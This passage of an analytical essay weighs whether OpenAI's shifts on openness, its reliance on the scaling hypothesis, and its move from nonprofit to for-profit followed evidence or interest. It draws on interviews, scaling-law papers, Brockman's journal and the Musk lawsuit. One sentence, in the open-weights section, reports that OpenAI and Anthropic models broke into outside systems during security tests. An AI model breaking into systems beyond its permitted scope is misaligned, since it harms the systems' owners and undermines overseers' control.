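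He told Fortune (2023) that the main reason for the secrecy was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. He told Vincent that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build and that "many many companies" wanted to do the same. He said safety was a less salient reason than competition for now, "but it's going to change".

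The third occasion was a Stanford talk, excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). An interviewer asks whether safety or the need for money drove the decision. Sutskever answers that capabilities were "still not that high" and that AI was "in the competitive phase". He calls open-sourcing "a great thing" for weak models but says it would become obviously irresponsible at some higher level of capability. His example is an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, renting the space and hiring the technicians. He also raises the best argument against his own position, that openness stops the few companies building AI from concentrating power.

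These answers make it very unlikely that Sutskever was lying about his motives. Someone using safety as a cover story would not keep telling interviewers that competition mattered more. But the answers are hard to reconcile with what he also told Vincent, that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research.

It isn't clear what OpenAI had been wrong about. If openness is good for weak models, and even GPT-4 was too weak for safety to be the main concern, then by Sutskever's own standard OpenAI had been right to publish its earlier work. He had also told Musk in 2016 that openness would have to end, so this wasn't a recent discovery. It would have been more accurate to say that OpenAI had always expected to become less open, and that competition had made it do so sooner. Perhaps Sutskever meant only that the public ideal of 2015 was a mistake because it would eventually apply to *artificial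 general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But readers of "we were wrong" would reasonably think that OpenAI had learned something new about the danger.

His answers also limit what the 2016 email can prove. In 2016 he predicted that OpenAI would stop sharing its science as AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, and the Charter later named safety and security as the future reason for publishing less. The safety argument was therefore old and probably sincere, but he said in 2023 that it was not yet the main reason for the decision about GPT-4.

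OpenAI's leaders may not have agreed on the main reason for the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*, Altman had given safety as the main reason for moving away from open source. He may have been thinking of model weights, for which the safety case for secrecy is stronger, or he and Sutskever may have supported the same policy for different reasons.

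If safety had been the main reason, OpenAI would probably also have discussed how secrecy affects safety. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people can't tell where a model is likely to fail without knowing what data it learned from. Sutskever granted that there was "merit" in letting more people study models, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI was withholding its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology", and he did not answer when asked whether the data included pirated material. Legal risk is a third possible motive, which OpenAI did not mention in its report.

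In its 2024 submission, OpenAI cited its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, which had found no significant additional risk. OpenAI could not have known this when it launched GPT-4, and uncertainty is a reasonable ground for withholding details. But it still withheld the details after it had the result, which is what one would expect if its main reason was competition.

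### The partial return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model with open weights. On January 31, a Reddit user asked Altman whether he would consider publishing OpenAI's research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he said he was in favor and that OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy". He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. In the same session he predicted that OpenAI would have "less of a lead" than in previous years.

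The competition had visibly changed, but Altman did not claim to have learned that openness was safer than OpenAI had thought. If secrecy had protected OpenAI's lead in 2023, it protected that lead less once a competitor was giving away a similar product. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, told Fortune (2025) that an open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who didn't want to use ChatGPT or its API.

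DeepSeek may have contributed to the change for a more creditable reason. Withholding a model does less to protect the public when anyone can download one of similar strength. OpenAI had reasoned this way long before it was convenient, releasing a medium-sized GPT-2 in May 2019 partly because many others could already train something similar. In its 2024 submission, ten months before Altman's remark, it also said that the best American AI industry would include open weights as well as paid access. So DeepSeek probably gave OpenAI a reason to act on a belief that it already held and had mostly applied to smaller projects, such as its speech recognition model Whisper.

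In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The Reddit user had asked about research, and OpenAI changed less there, since it continued to keep the methods behind its leading models secret.

The release did come with safety evidence. OpenAI had written in 2024 that anyone releasing weights should first test how far a malicious user could modify the model. It did this by training the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the result stayed below the level it classed as high risk. This turn had more relevant evidence behind it than any other since GPT-2. But Altman had announced the plan in the spring, before OpenAI had those results, so they were not the reason for the release, though they could have stopped it.

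By the summer of 2026, the case for caution looked stronger. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security tests, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached the frontier with weights that anyone could download. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google behind a letter supporting open weights. Sutskever had predicted in 2023 that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. He had since left OpenAI, which now supported open weights, at least in public.

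OpenAI went on selling closed models, so its position was consistent. A company can support open weights for most models and keep the most dangerous ones closed, which is roughly what Sutskever recommended at Stanford. But a company that cared only about revenue would do the same, since the strongest models are also the ones customers pay most for.

### Meta's change in the other direction

Meta started from the opposite position. In a 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer because more people could examine them. He also said openly that releasing them didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because the company didn't make its money by selling access to models. His belief suited Meta's business as much as secrecy suited OpenAI's.

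In April 2026 Meta launched a new leading model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. Zuckerberg had earlier argued that openness makes models safer because outsiders can find their flaws. The decision is hard to reconcile with that argument, which should apply most strongly to the most capable model. In 2025 he had allowed for exceptions, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. But he didn't say how capable a model would have to be before it was too dangerous to release, so outsiders can't check whether Muse Spark had reached that level.

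Meta then released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights in August 2026. Two weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that broad access to powerful AI is a safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling the future. So he still argues for openness but no longer applies that argument to every model.

OpenAI and Meta now both advocate open weights while keeping their leading models closed. They may have reached this position because more capable models are more dangerous to release, or because such models are very expensive to build and neither company wants to hand them to competitors. Meta was most open when it had the least to lose commercially by giving models away, which favors the second explanation. But its models were also weaker then, so the timing fits the first explanation too.

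### Evidence, interest or both

A defender of OpenAI can point out that Sutskever held the later view before the company had any revenue, and that the company warned the public in 2018. It also withheld GPT-2 when it had no product to protect, was ridiculed for it, and released the model when the harm it feared did not appear. People who were only inventing excuses would be unlikely to leave a record like that. The defender can add that the models became far more capable and that people misused them.

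A critic can accept all of this and still point out that since 2020, when OpenAI first had something to sell, its large decisions about openness have all suited its commercial position. It closed the weights when it launched a product, hid its methods when competitors were catching up, and returned to open weights when a competitor's free model had reduced its lead. These aren't three independent pieces of evidence, because the first two decisions could both be explained by the fact that capable models are valuable and risky. The return to open weights in 2025 is harder to explain by safety alone. Models were more capable by then, which on Sutskever's reasoning should have made OpenAI less willing to release weights.

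The critic has the better explanation of OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, mainly because Sutskever gave that explanation himself. The defender is right that he had believed in the danger for years, but OpenAI could still have withheld the methods for another reason. It remains unknown whether it would have done so if secrecy had cost it money. GPT-2 shows that fear of misuse could influence the company when little revenue was at stake, but no later decision about openness has set that fear against a large commercial interest.

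In April 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would "be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". By that standard, OpenAI would have had to state in the 2023 GPT-4 report what Sutskever told reporters, that competition was the main reason for its secrecy and that he expected safety to become one later.

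## The scaling hypothesis and the case for raising capital

OpenAI's leaders have attributed their need for money to the *scaling hypothesis*, the view that enlarging models, data and computing power (*compute*) is the main way to make AI more capable. If the hypothesis is right, a laboratory's progress depends heavily on how much it can spend, so the belief is convenient for a company raising money. It is also better supported by published evidence than most beliefs that AI companies have cited when changing course.

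### What the founders believed before the results

In 2017 an OpenAI system beat a top player of Dota 2, a complicated multiplayer video game. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) describes what the founders later told the jury in Musk's lawsuit. Altman testified that Musk responded to the victory by saying they had to find far more capital. Sutskever testified that the victory started the discussion about creating a for-profit company, because progress in AI requires "a big computer". He reasoned that the brain is a big computer, with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses.

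The match was weak evidence for that conclusion. It showed that a system could master a very complex game through reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. OpenAI would have had to compare systems trained with different amounts of compute to find out how extra compute affects performance. The analogy with the brain suggests how large a computer might have to be, but not that size alone would be enough.

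Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, set out a more careful version of the scaling hypothesis in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled arguing that clever new methods matter much less than about seven other things: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that remains useful as training grows, and two technical conditions for keeping the calculations stable. He said he still believes this. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* accepts his account of his earlier view.

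His dates are less reliable. He places the document in 2017 but also says GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. The founders were already discussing a for-profit company in 2017, so if he wrote the document a year later, he wrote it after the hypothesis had become useful for raising money.

Amodei also told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought the odds were about even. He now sees a 90 percent chance that AI will reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. If both estimates are about the same claim, he is treating the evidence since 2019 as nine times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. That is a large update, but seven years of results could justify it.

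OpenAI's first public numbers described spending. In May 2018, *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. It suggested preparing for much more capable systems as long as the trend continued. Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how soon such growth would make experiments unaffordable. The trend did stall, with *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimating less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the earlier rate would have produced about ten. Companies choose how fast to increase their spending, and the trend could not show how much better a model becomes when they do.

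### The power law

Researchers at OpenAI measured that in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They recorded each model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute, the loss followed a simple equation:

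L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Multiplying the compute by ten divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which cuts it by about 11 percent. The next 11 percent cut takes another tenfold increase. The table shows what this would cost if the first model cost $1 million to train (an invented figure) and compute never got cheaper.

| Compute | Remaining loss | Cost |
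|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | $1 million |
| 10× | 89% | $10 million |
| 100× | 79% | $100 million |
| 1,000× | 71% | $1 billion |
| 1,000,000× | 50% | $1 trillion |

A small cut in loss can still be useful. At a loss of 3, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 5 percent. Cutting the loss by 11 percent raises that probability to about 7 percent across all the text the model processes.

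Kaplan and colleagues also described the limits of their result. The loss must eventually level off, because nobody can predict language perfectly. They calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of about ten, and expected the law to fail by then. They added that someone still had to check whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. A more recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), likewise treats such laws as local descriptions of the data rather than universal theorems.

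### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide a compute budget also turned out to be wrong. They recommended spending most new compute on larger models, so that a lab with 100 times the compute would make its model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by ten times each in this example.

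They then tested the claim by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the size and four times the data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 was one of the large models that followed from Kaplan's advice. It had only about 1.7 training tokens per parameter.

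*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to Hoffmann's proportions was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and four times as much for one the size of Google's PaLM. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the two teams' disagreement to Kaplan's decision to leave some parameters out of the count, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputes the precision that Hoffmann's team claimed for one of its estimates.

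### The best candidate for honest updating

The belief that scale improves models passes more of the tests for an honest change of mind than anything OpenAI said about openness. OpenAI published it as an equation with specific numbers and said where the equation should break down. A competitor found a mistake, and the field accepted the correction. Rivals also spent their own money on the idea. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and about 1.4 tokens for each, close to what Kaplan recommended, so Google seems to have accepted OpenAI's mistake along with the idea that scale improves models.

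Agreement among rivals is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google could afford scale even more easily than OpenAI could. The early skepticism at Microsoft is more informative, because the company had money to spend and still needed persuading. According to O'Brien, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that most people there doubted OpenAI's claims when Microsoft was deciding whether to invest.

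But the power law was measured too late to explain why OpenAI's founders first sought capital. In 2018, Musk wrote to the other founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Kaplan's paper came out in January 2020, and although people inside OpenAI had seen early results in 2019, nobody could have cited them in 2017. The founders had already bet on scale by the time the measurements gave them good reason to keep believing in it.

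### From better models to this company

People who cite the scaling hypothesis to justify raising money usually make four claims, each meant to follow from the one before: scale improves models, a serious laboratory needs billions of dollars, a nonprofit can't compete, and the company raising the money should build the technology. The scaling laws are evidence only for the first claim.

Whether a laboratory needs billions depends on how good its models have to be and how cheaply it can improve them. Hoffmann's correction was worth up to four times the compute and cost nothing to adopt. Defenders can reply that rivals will adopt the same savings, so a laboratory with equally good methods and more money will stay ahead. Recent budgets seem to support them. Brockman testified that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize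 Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026). But AI companies use much of their compute to answer customers' questions, an expense that a laboratory without customers wouldn't have.

Defenders of the claim that a nonprofit can't compete can point to the funding gap. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in total but thought it needed billions every year. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that people can build big things with nonprofit money alone, but that AI was a risky investment in those years. Sutskever testified that OpenAI had sought donations with some "reasonable success", but that the consensus was to become a for-profit, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

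They may well have been right about the money, but the claim assumes that OpenAI had to compete with Google to build the most capable models. A charity could have studied smaller models, and the largest in Kaplan's experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters. It could also have asked governments for money. Neither choice would have put OpenAI at the frontier, but experiments on loss can't show whether its mission required it to be there.

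The usual defense of the last claim is that if scale works, someone with money will build powerful AI, so it had better be someone careful. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether the company is more careful than its rivals, and on whether another competitor makes the others more careful or only makes them hurry.

The founders' own choices suggest that interest had more influence here. Musk tried to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and later started xAI. Altman stayed and led OpenAI. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the colleagues who recognized the scaling hypothesis with him in 2019 and 2020 became his co-founders at Anthropic. Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI). All four had seen much of the same evidence for scale, and each concluded that the right company to build the technology was one he would lead. They may all have been sincere,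 but they can't have reached such different conclusions from the shared evidence alone.

A strong first claim can also make the whole chain seem stronger than it is. Suppose an investor is 99 percent sure that scale improves models, and gives each of the three later claims an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

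### Whether companies chose scaling because they could fund it

Critics suspect that the causation ran the other way, and that companies with access to capital settled on the method that made capital decisive. The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* makes this criticism. Sutskever, an insider, has given it some support. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that companies love scaling because it offers "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A chief executive can tell investors roughly how much ten times the compute will improve a model, but can't promise that a group of researchers will have a good idea. Sutskever also complained that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas.

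This could happen without anyone being dishonest. If investors prefer predictable returns, laboratories that believe in scale will get more money and hire more people, until most of the field works for them. Agreement in the field about scale would then partly reflect who got funded.

The models kept improving, which would be very hard to explain if scaling had been only a story for investors. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that larger training runs were still producing gains and that Anthropic saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning, across a wide variety of tasks. *AI #196*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that in late 2026 OpenAI published how the *perplexity* of its models, another way of expressing loss, had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Zvi also reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem unsolved since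 1859. He says the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

They are less useful against a more modest version of the criticism. Companies improved their data and training methods while adding compute, so the gains don't show how much scale contributed. Nobody knows what other approaches would have achieved with the same money. The newer claims about reinforcement learning are also harder to check than the original claims of 2020, which included an equation that outsiders could test and correct. When Patel pointed out to Amodei that no publicly known scaling law covers reinforcement learning, Amodei replied that other companies had published similar curves for mathematics contests.

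### Sutskever's "age of research"

In the same 2025 interview, Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He argued that training data is finite and that models still generalize much worse than people do, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Two days after reporting the interview, The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) added that he had clarified on X that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

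Critics who suspect that OpenAI believed in scale because that belief helped it raise money should be equally suspicious of Sutskever's claim that ideas matter more than spending. SSI had raised $3 billion, and Patel told Sutskever that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. A laboratory that can't outspend its rivals benefits if investors and recruits believe that claim. Sutskever also declined to describe his ideas, saying that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He may have had good commercial reasons, but his claim was harder to test than the one Kaplan published.

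Some evidence counts in Sutskever's favor. He said in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Anyone he persuaded that scaling was running out might have valued that stake less. But he also had his own company to promote, which gave him an interest in making the argument. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a report that he had earlier told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's. The view was therefore not new in November, but he was already running SSI when he expressed it.

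In July 2026, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, invested in SSI. SSI announced that it would increase its compute tenfold within a year because "our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This could be rationalization, since Sutskever became keener on compute when he could afford it. But it is also consistent with his earlier views. He had told Patel that more compute helps anyone trying to build the best system, and he had recommended finding an idea before scaling it.

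By then, investors were also willing to fund research. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count of 29 new research labs that had together raised $23 billion, though fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. So founders could now raise money by pitching "the age of research" instead of scale.

SSI's tenfold increase in compute could test whether Sutskever has found something the larger companies missed. Under Kaplan's law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. If SSI gets a much larger cut and lets outsiders check, that will be evidence that he has.

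## OpenAI's move from nonprofit to for-profit and the private record of it

Because OpenAI's founders had bet on scale, they needed more money than donors seemed likely to give. A company with shareholders could raise that money and could also make the founders rich, so they had both an argument for creating one and a financial interest in doing so. Outsiders usually have to guess how much each mattered. In this case, Musk sued, and his lawyers obtained the private journal that Greg Brockman kept while the founders were deciding.

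### The negotiations of 2017

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw. In 2017 Musk was giving $5 million a quarter and, according to Brockman's notes, complained that this made him the source of 70 percent of the cash.

Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all considered a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to Musk's court filings, reproduces notes of a call that September in which Musk said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to something that was "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary company. The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also commits itself to a public purpose. Musk wanted the nonprofit to survive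 "in some form", and OpenAI says he created a public benefit corporation for the project soon afterwards.

Musk's lawyers later quoted only the words about a philanthropic endeavor, as evidence that he had wanted OpenAI to remain a charity, and the judge's summary of the facts uses the phrase the same way. In the full notes, Musk is describing a company, so OpenAI has a fair complaint about the quotation.

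The talks failed over control. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and full control, and said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman repeated the figure at trial. On September 20, Musk emailed the others to either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI. Musk then began arguing that OpenAI should merge with Tesla.

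### What Brockman wrote, and when

Four journal entries matter most. The dates below are the ones in the judge's order.

| Date | What Brockman wrote | What he was considering |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" | Whether to accept Musk's terms |
| November 6, 2017 | If "three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Whether to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit |
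| November 6, 2017, after meeting Musk | Converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt" | Whether to take the nonprofit from Musk |
| Days later | "it would be nice to be making the billions" | Whether to "flip to a for profit" |

Press accounts are unclear or wrong about some of these entries. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* dates an entry weighing money against the mission to August, but this may not be the entry about a billion dollars. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* wrongly reports that Brockman "described his public commitment to OpenAI's nonprofit mission as 'a lie'". He wrote that they could not say they were committed, because the statement would turn out to have been a lie if they converted soon afterwards.

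In his next lines, which OpenAI published, Brockman drafts what they could say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". OpenAI adds that "commit" meant accepting Musk's terms that autumn. Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for a time and agree not to poach staff. They never accepted, and OpenAI says Brockman was explaining to himself why accepting would be deceptive.

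That reading of the line about a lie is plausible, but it doesn't account for the rest of the entry. Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He predicted that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of hiding that they still wanted a for-profit, "just without him".

Just before the question about a billion dollars, Brockman called this the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the leader he would pick. He then wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both their ability to choose and "the economics". So he seems to have been comparing one for-profit deal with another, rather than a for-profit with a charity. The entry is good evidence that he cared how much he would earn, but weaker evidence that this was why he wanted OpenAI to become a company.

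Brockman testified that he used the journal to explore views, including ones he did not settle on. He would probably have said so whether or not it was true, so the entries are better evidence, and they show someone undecided. The November 6 notes quote Sutskever as having "some pref for b-corp" but saying that he could be happy in the nonprofit. After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman records the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". By the end he has ranked three options: a B-corp with a suitable control structure, a nonprofit with a lot of funding, and quitting to start something else. Notes in *OpenAI Email Archives* record that Altman also found Brockman's and Sutskever's messages inconsistent during the talks, and that he lost a lot of trust in them.

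### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI did not convert within three months. In January 2018 its leaders considered raising $10 billion by selling a new digital currency, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to this and then withdrew his support, and that the others had also lost interest in the idea by then. That month Brockman still told Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit", because the moral high ground was its biggest tool. Musk left the board on February 20.

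A few weeks later, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and services. Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered in an internal email whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott's employer stood to gain from such a venture, and he had no reason to take Musk's side. His reaction suggests that a well-informed outsider would have understood OpenAI's original promise much as Musk now says he did.

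OpenAI set up the new company, OpenAI L.P., on September 19, 2018, according to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against Musk. It announced the company the following March. Investors and employees could earn only a "capped return", and the nonprofit would receive the rest. But an OpenAI representative testified that the cap for the whole company was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit also moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the company.

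Microsoft made three large investments under this arrangement, each with a limit on what it could take out.

| Date | Invested | Limit on Microsoft's return | Limit as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, growing 20 percent a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

OpenAI defends these terms by saying that nobody would have given it the money otherwise. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to donate billions and wanted a financial return. The falling multiples fit that defense, since the earliest investors took the largest risk and would have demanded the most. But the last limit does not seem like much of a restraint, because it grows 20 percent a year and so doubles in about four years.

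Altman did tell Musk about the company, sending him draft terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, but Musk answered neither. The draft announcement stressed that investors should "never expect a profit", which was a reasonable warning about risk but gave no hint of the $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap was or how much the nonprofit was handing over.

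In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, with the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Microsoft received 27 percent of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent and the power to appoint and remove every director. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in January 2026. In 2022 Altman had discussed with Microsoft a restructuring intended partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", so the 2025 change left the nonprofit with more power than that plan would have.

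### What the court decided

Musk asked the court to stop the conversion before any trial, and Gonzalez Rogers refused. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide his main claims in its favor without a trial. It argued that he had no standing to enforce a charitable trust, that nobody had made a misrepresentation he could sue over, that he had not justifiably relied on one, and that he had sued too late.

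She rejected the request on January 15, 2026. At that stage a judge takes the evidence in the light most favorable to the other side, here Musk, and asks only whether there is a real factual dispute, not who is right. In discussing Musk's fraud claim, she cited the journal and wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". The Next Web dropped "could be read to" and reported her as writing that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", which turns a possible reading into something close to a finding.

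After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours on May 18 and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors considered two claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They did not consider the fraud claim, for which the judge had cited the journal in January. Under the verdict form, jurors who found a claim late were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

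So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise or whether Brockman deceived anyone. The time limit for suing generally starts when someone discovers a wrong or should have discovered it. The cutoff fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jury evidently thought Musk had enough information by then to sue. That supports OpenAI's claim that it changed its structure openly, at least from 2018, but it has little bearing on how candid the founders were with him in November 2017.

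Musk promised to appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as "a fig leaf" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Other claims between the parties, mostly about competition law, are still pending, so Musk needs her permission to appeal this part separately. He asked for it on May 19. When Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reviewed the case, some time after August 10, she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets.

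### What the journal can establish

Judging by the journal, what the founders told Musk was true but incomplete. Brockman's notes record what he and Sutskever told him in November: "we wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". They did go on to raise money, but they didn't tell Musk that they would have preferred a company without him. OpenAI replies in a post that their preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that they had shared it with Musk and his staff. The same post says that they "privately considered" removing him from the board. Musk could have known that they liked the idea of a for-profit without knowing that they wanted one without him, and Brockman felt bad about the second.

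The journal shows that Brockman knew he was withholding something Musk would care about. It doesn't show a strategic misstatement, at least in November, because he believed the words he recorded saying. The assurance in January 2018 is more doubtful. Someone whose first choice is a B-corp can still sincerely try to make a nonprofit work, but "try our best" suggests more enthusiasm than the journal does. The September assurances came six weeks before the November entry and may have been sincere when Altman and Brockman gave them.

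Brockman's journal shows clearly that he wanted a for-profit, wanted Musk gone, and wanted to be rich. It is much less clear about what he intended to do, since he was still ranking his options after the meeting. Someone could make a good case against him by quoting only the wishes, or for him by quoting only the doubts.

These lines are also weaker evidence because lawyers searched for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder who cares mostly about the mission has a 1 percent chance of writing something greedy on any page of his journal, and a founder who cares mostly about money has a 5 percent chance. On a page picked at random, a greedy line would be five times as likely in the second founder's journal. But a lawyer who reads 300 pages will find at least one such line in about 95 percent of the first founder's journals and nearly all of the second's, so finding one barely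 distinguishes them. Brockman's journal runs to hundreds of pages. However, he wrote about money while deciding OpenAI's future, which makes those lines stronger evidence than the calculation suggests.

### Whether money or the argument did the work

The argument for raising capital was sincere. Musk made it himself, the judge treated the founders' concern about it as undisputed, and Sutskever testified to it. But the need was less urgent in 2017 than OpenAI's later accounts suggest. Brockman estimated that OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Still, $150 million was about four times what Musk gave OpenAI in total, and the founders expected to need $10 billion eventually.

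Brockman thus had a good reason to want a for-profit and a personal one, and he wrote down both. We can't tell from his journal whether he would have reached the same conclusion without the personal reason. He might have supported a for-profit that paid him nothing, because he thought the mission required one. Or the prospect of a fortune might have made him give up on donors sooner.

One entry comes closer to separating the motives. Brockman wrote that they would have preferred the B-corp, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla". Musk was offering Tesla as a source of cash, which should have tempted founders who cared only about capital, and those who cared only about wealth would probably have done better with Tesla shares than with a nonprofit salary. Ranking Tesla last makes most sense if they wanted independence from Musk. Sutskever gave a practical reason for wanting it, saying he wouldn't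 want to be locked into Tesla. Altman gave a reason of principle at trial, testifying that they had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person".

Altman's motive in November 2017 was different again. According to Brockman's notes, he said that he held his views weakly and mostly wanted the other two to be motivated. He was willing to "figure out the b-corp" for them because they might be unhappy in the nonprofit. If the notes are accurate, at least one of the people who chose the new structure was going along with colleagues he wanted to keep.

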